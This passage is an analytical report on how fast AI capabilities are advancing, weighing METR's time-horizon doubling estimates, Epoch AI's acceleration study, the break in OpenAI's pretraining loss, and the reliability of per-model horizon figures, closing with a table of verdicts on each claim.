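| METR's 50% time horizon, as a logarithm | Mostly software tasks | January 2024 | Strong |
| Combined maths index | MATH Level 5, FrontierMath, OTIS Mock AIME and MathArena | September 2024 | Strong |
| WeirdML V2 index | Coding with five attempts and no external tools | January 2025 | None |

Epoch fitted an item response model to results for individual questions for the two indexes it built. This avoids false changes in the trend when scores are near their minimum or maximum.

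Epoch then prepared each measure's data in four ways. The first version included only models that set a record when they came out, and the second included the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The third used the best score available each day, so it stayed flat between records. The fourth connected successive records with straight lines, which guards against mistaking more frequent releases for faster progress.

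It fitted eight curves to each version:

- a single straight line;
- two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest;
- a line with at most one bend, if the data justified it;
- five curves that steepen gradually, from a line with a slowly growing slope, through a quadratic, a power law and an exponential, to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date.

Epoch first fitted each curve to a short early period and used it to predict later results. It then added one observation, refitted the curves and repeated the process. The main test was the typical error over the following six months, a period Epoch had chosen in advance. To see whether a narrow win depended on particular observations, it removed single observations, or blocks of a tenth of the daily data, and checked whether a different curve won.

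On the first three measures, the two separate lines predicted best. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as other models. The conclusion held for all four ways of preparing the data, so Epoch's choice of models is unlikely to have created the acceleration.

Several of the steepening curves predicted almost as well, so the study doesn't show whether the pace increased once or is still increasing. The two possibilities give very different forecasts. At a constant four months per doubling, horizons grow 64-fold in two years. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, they grow about 400-fold.

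The three positive results are also less independent than they look, because FrontierMath and OTIS Mock AIME contribute to both the Epoch index and the maths index. The curves had to predict unseen data, but the analysts already knew that reasoning models had done unusually well when they decided to give those models a separate line. That line may also reflect more than reasoning, because at about the same time developers increased both the computing power that models use to answer and the amount of reinforcement learning, which trains a model on the results of its own attempts.

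WeirdML is a weak counterexample. Epoch suggests that the benchmark's limits on attempts and tools may hide the skills that recent training improved. WeirdML also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, compared with two and a half years for Epoch's main index. With equally frequent releases and equal scatter, a slope estimated from one year of data is about four times as uncertain as one estimated from two and a half, so a real change of pace could easily go undetected.

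nostalgebraist found that the acceleration came from OpenAI's models, and Lewis argues that newer benchmarks separate models more sharply, so its meaning is disputed. In METR's series, at least, the conversion into minutes doesn't create the acceleration. The ability scores that Nguyen and Fithian estimated match METR's published horizons almost exactly once they are on a suitable scale, so both show the same bend. AI systems started improving faster in coding and mathematics in 2024, but the size and cause of the change are less certain.

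### A doubling every 3.6 months

METR's update of 20 November 2026 put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. Kinniment and colleagues tested public models on tasks relevant to AI research. The 27-hour horizon comes from the new, harder tasks, which all have answers a program can check. On coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested. Such tasks can no longer show much further improvement when the pass mark is the average human result.

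The doubling time depends on where the window starts and on how the old and new suites compare. The table below gives rough doubling times from three starting points to the 27-hour horizon, dated to November 2026. The last column assumes that the newest horizon is too long. It removes 0.8 of a doubling for the change of suite, the amount METR's January revision added to growth since GPT-4, and 0.64 of a doubling for noise in the task lengths, the amount METR's correction removed from Claude Opus 4.6's horizon.

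| Start of the window | Doublings | Doubling time | With both corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 9.2 minutes (May 2024) | 7.5 | 4.0 months | 5.0 months |
| Best model, one hour (March 2025) | 4.8 | 4.2 months | 6.0 months |
| o3, 110 minutes (April 2025) | 3.9 | 4.9 months | 7.8 months |

These doubling times are cruder than ones from a line fitted to every model, and they are too long if the 27-hour model came out before November. If it came out in August, the uncorrected figures would be 3.6, 3.6 and 4.1 months. METR's estimate is therefore plausible, though at the fast end. With both corrections, the doubling time stays well below seven months over the longest window, but the acceleration would disappear over the shortest.

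The horizon data fit a faster pace that began in 2024 and has since continued. A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, and in January 2026 METR had already estimated 109 days for models since 2024 on its old suite and 89 days on its new one. The 3.6-month figure therefore isn't evidence that progress sped up again during 2026.

### The break in OpenAI's pretraining loss

A different kind of measurement did change sharply in 2026. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token in a text. Its loss, or log-perplexity, measures how badly it predicts text that it has not seen:

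$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

Here $p$ is the probability the model gave to each token $x_i$ that actually came next. A lower loss means better prediction. Loss does not depend on human timings or pass marks, so it avoids many of the problems in this field.

In November 2026, OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed set of code from its own codebase. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two lines to the data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a 2026 post for METR. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give ratios from about four to ten.

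In a research note of 5 December, METR compared the loss data with the Epoch Capabilities Index and its own METR Capability Index (MCI), and neither index shows a matching break in early 2026. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) summarises the note in Swedish. Random error could hardly hide a large change in the Epoch index. If its pace had doubled from 14 points a year, it would have gained about 10 extra points in nine months, compared with an error of roughly 1 to 1.5 points per model.

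In the note, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich suggest that models may also differ in how well they use extra output, such as long written reasoning. Progress in this skill can raise benchmark scores while pretraining loss barely changes, and both indexes let models write as much as they need. METR says its notes get less review than its full reports and don't necessarily represent the organisation's view.

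There is good evidence for the first half of this explanation. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Reinforcement learning accounts for much of that gain. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss doesn't depend on this later stage of training.

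The second half requires two changes to offset each other by coincidence. Suppose that until 2025 the index gained 1 point a year from better pretraining and 13 from better use of output. If each source contributed 7 points in 2026, the total would still rise by 14, but only because the contribution from pretraining grew by as much as the other shrank. A developer could produce this pattern by moving staff and computing power from one stage to the other, though nobody has shown that OpenAI did.

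One way to test the hypothesis is to measure what models can do without writing out their reasoning. If the hypothesis is right, those scores should have started rising faster in early 2026. GPT-6 Astra's score on such a test already exceeds a forecast for 2028 based on data up to April 2026. This gives the hypothesis some support, but one model is not enough to settle the question.

The break may also be smaller than it looks. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) raises the concern that the chart may not correct for a change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o in how OpenAI divides text into tokens. If the newer method uses fewer, longer tokens, each one is harder to predict, and the loss per token rises even if the model is just as good. The total fall before 2026 was only about 0.08, so if the change had hidden another 0.08, the early slope would double and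 the ratio would drop from 7 to about 3.5. Mowshowitz also reports that Toby Ord suspects a measurement artifact and that OpenAI acknowledges its test set is small, but Mowshowitz doubts that the whole break is an artifact.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a page on LessWrong, gives a simpler explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. In that case, the steep line shows a company catching up, and its slope should not last. Averaged over the whole period since 2022, loss fell by roughly 0.05 a year, about twice the early rate.

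Anthropic's data fit this reading fairly well. After Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve on 4 December, METR added that the company's loss also seemed to fall faster in 2026, but less clearly. METR also noted that Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was nearly flat. The two companies measure loss on different text, so their numbers can't be compared directly. For now, the break is evidence about OpenAI's pretraining, not about the pace of AI capability in general.

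### The horizon of a named model

Statements such as "this model has a 12-hour horizon" are much less reliable than the long-run trend. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, for example, can change a lot depending on the analysis. The first four rows come from METR's own analyses, and the last applies the full range of increases that ErnestScribbler found across models.

| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon |
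|---|---|
| METR's published estimate | 12.0 hours |
| Same slope for every model | 8.3 hours |
| Corrected for noise in task lengths | 7.6 hours |
| Without tasks that have public solutions | 7.2 hours |
| Counting failed human attempts | 15 to 18 hours |

The difference between 7 and 18 hours is 1.3 doublings, or nearly five months of progress at one doubling every 3.6 months. The limited number of tasks adds random error on top of that.

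Single estimates can also mislead for models in the middle of the range. *How to game the METR plot* notes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 59 minutes although it succeeded on nearly 60% of tasks that take one to two hours. It failed every task between two and four hours, which pulled the whole curve down. The suite had only six such tasks, most of them cybersecurity contests. The post suggests that Anthropic was avoiding training in that area for safety reasons. If so, the estimate partly reflected the subject of those six tasks rather than their length.

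An unusual horizon can therefore make a model look further ahead or behind than its results justify. METR's estimate placed Opus 4.5 about 4.5 months ahead of the trend. A commenter on the same post compared the model's success rates at each task length with those of earlier models and judged that it was only one or two months ahead, and that much of the remaining gap came from the curve fitting.

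Comparisons between two models on the same suite are more reliable than either model's horizon alone, because most errors in task lengths affect both models. An analyst can compare the models task by task and report how often each succeeded. A single horizon is good enough to show that a model can often complete tasks that take people several hours, but not whether its horizon has reached a full working day.

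### Tasks that no program can grade

METR's November update also included work that requires judgement, where there is less evidence of progress. In one test, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to score. According to Newsroom America, the staff considered none of them useful. In another test, the models judged the quality of philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

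The models have improved at designing evaluations. METR rates the work of newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Presumably a design can meet a minimum standard and still be of no use to an experienced researcher. The ratings also only rank the results and don't measure the size of the improvement, so they can't be used to calculate a doubling time or compare the rate of improvement with that in coding.

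A count of useful designs has a similar weakness near zero. Suppose an evaluation design must meet five separate requirements to be useful. If a model has a 50% chance of meeting each one, only 3% of its designs will be useful, and a batch of ten will probably contain none. At 70% the share rises to 17%, and at 90% to 59%. A long run of failures could therefore occur with either steady progress or little progress. Scoring each requirement separately would help to tell which.

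METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on them. Training may explain part of the shortfall, because reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the answer immediately. It is harder to apply to choices such as which research direction to pursue, where the result may not be clear for months.

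Epoch AI gives the same caution about its own study, because all three measures that accelerated lean towards programming and mathematics. Evidence from other areas is mixed. METR's 2025 comparison found growth in several domains beyond software, though their levels differed widely. Scores on the Remote Labor Index, which relies on human judges, rose steeply. But agents inside OpenAI had much shorter horizons than benchmarks suggest.

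The gap limits what the horizon trend implies for whole jobs. If judgement takes up 30% of the time in a research project and AI can't help with it, completing everything else instantly would make the project only 3.3 times as fast. AI is improving on some work that programs can't grade, but there is no good evidence that it is improving as fast there as on work they can grade.

### Verdicts

| Claim | Correction tried | Result | Verdict |
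|---|---|---|---|
| Capability has grown by orders of magnitude since 2019 | Assume several errors all inflate the newest horizon | Growth falls from 49,000-fold to about 3,000-fold | Holds for the length of software tasks |
| The method guarantees an exponential | Simulate slower progress, and fit other curves | Slower progress gives a flattening curve, and other fits to the real data give a similar trend | False, though horizons add little to overall accuracy on this suite |
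| Horizons doubled about every seven months up to 2025 | Recalculate task lengths and use subsets of tasks | Doubling times change by less than 10% after new task lengths, and subsets give similar but noisier trends | Holds as an average, but the pace was uneven |
| Progress sped up from 2024 | Four measures, four ways of preparing the data, eight curves and predictions of later results | Three measures accelerated, and WeirdML did not | Holds for coding and mathematics, with the size and cause uncertain |
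| Horizons now double every 3.6 months | Change the starting point, and allow for the new suite and noise | About 4 to 5 months since May 2024, but up to 8 since April 2025 | Plausible, but not a further speed-up in 2026 |
| AI progress sped up sharply in early 2026 | Compare OpenAI's pretraining loss with two capability indexes | Loss fell about seven times as fast, but neither index shows a break | Unproven, and METR's explanation of the mismatch is a hypothesis |
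| A named model has a particular horizon | Change the curve, the tasks and the human times | Claude Opus 4.6 ranges from 7 to 18 hours | Reliable only as a rough range |
| The trend holds beyond tasks a program can check | Test judgement, and compare with other kinds of work | Models are improving, but no measured rate exists for judgement | Not established |
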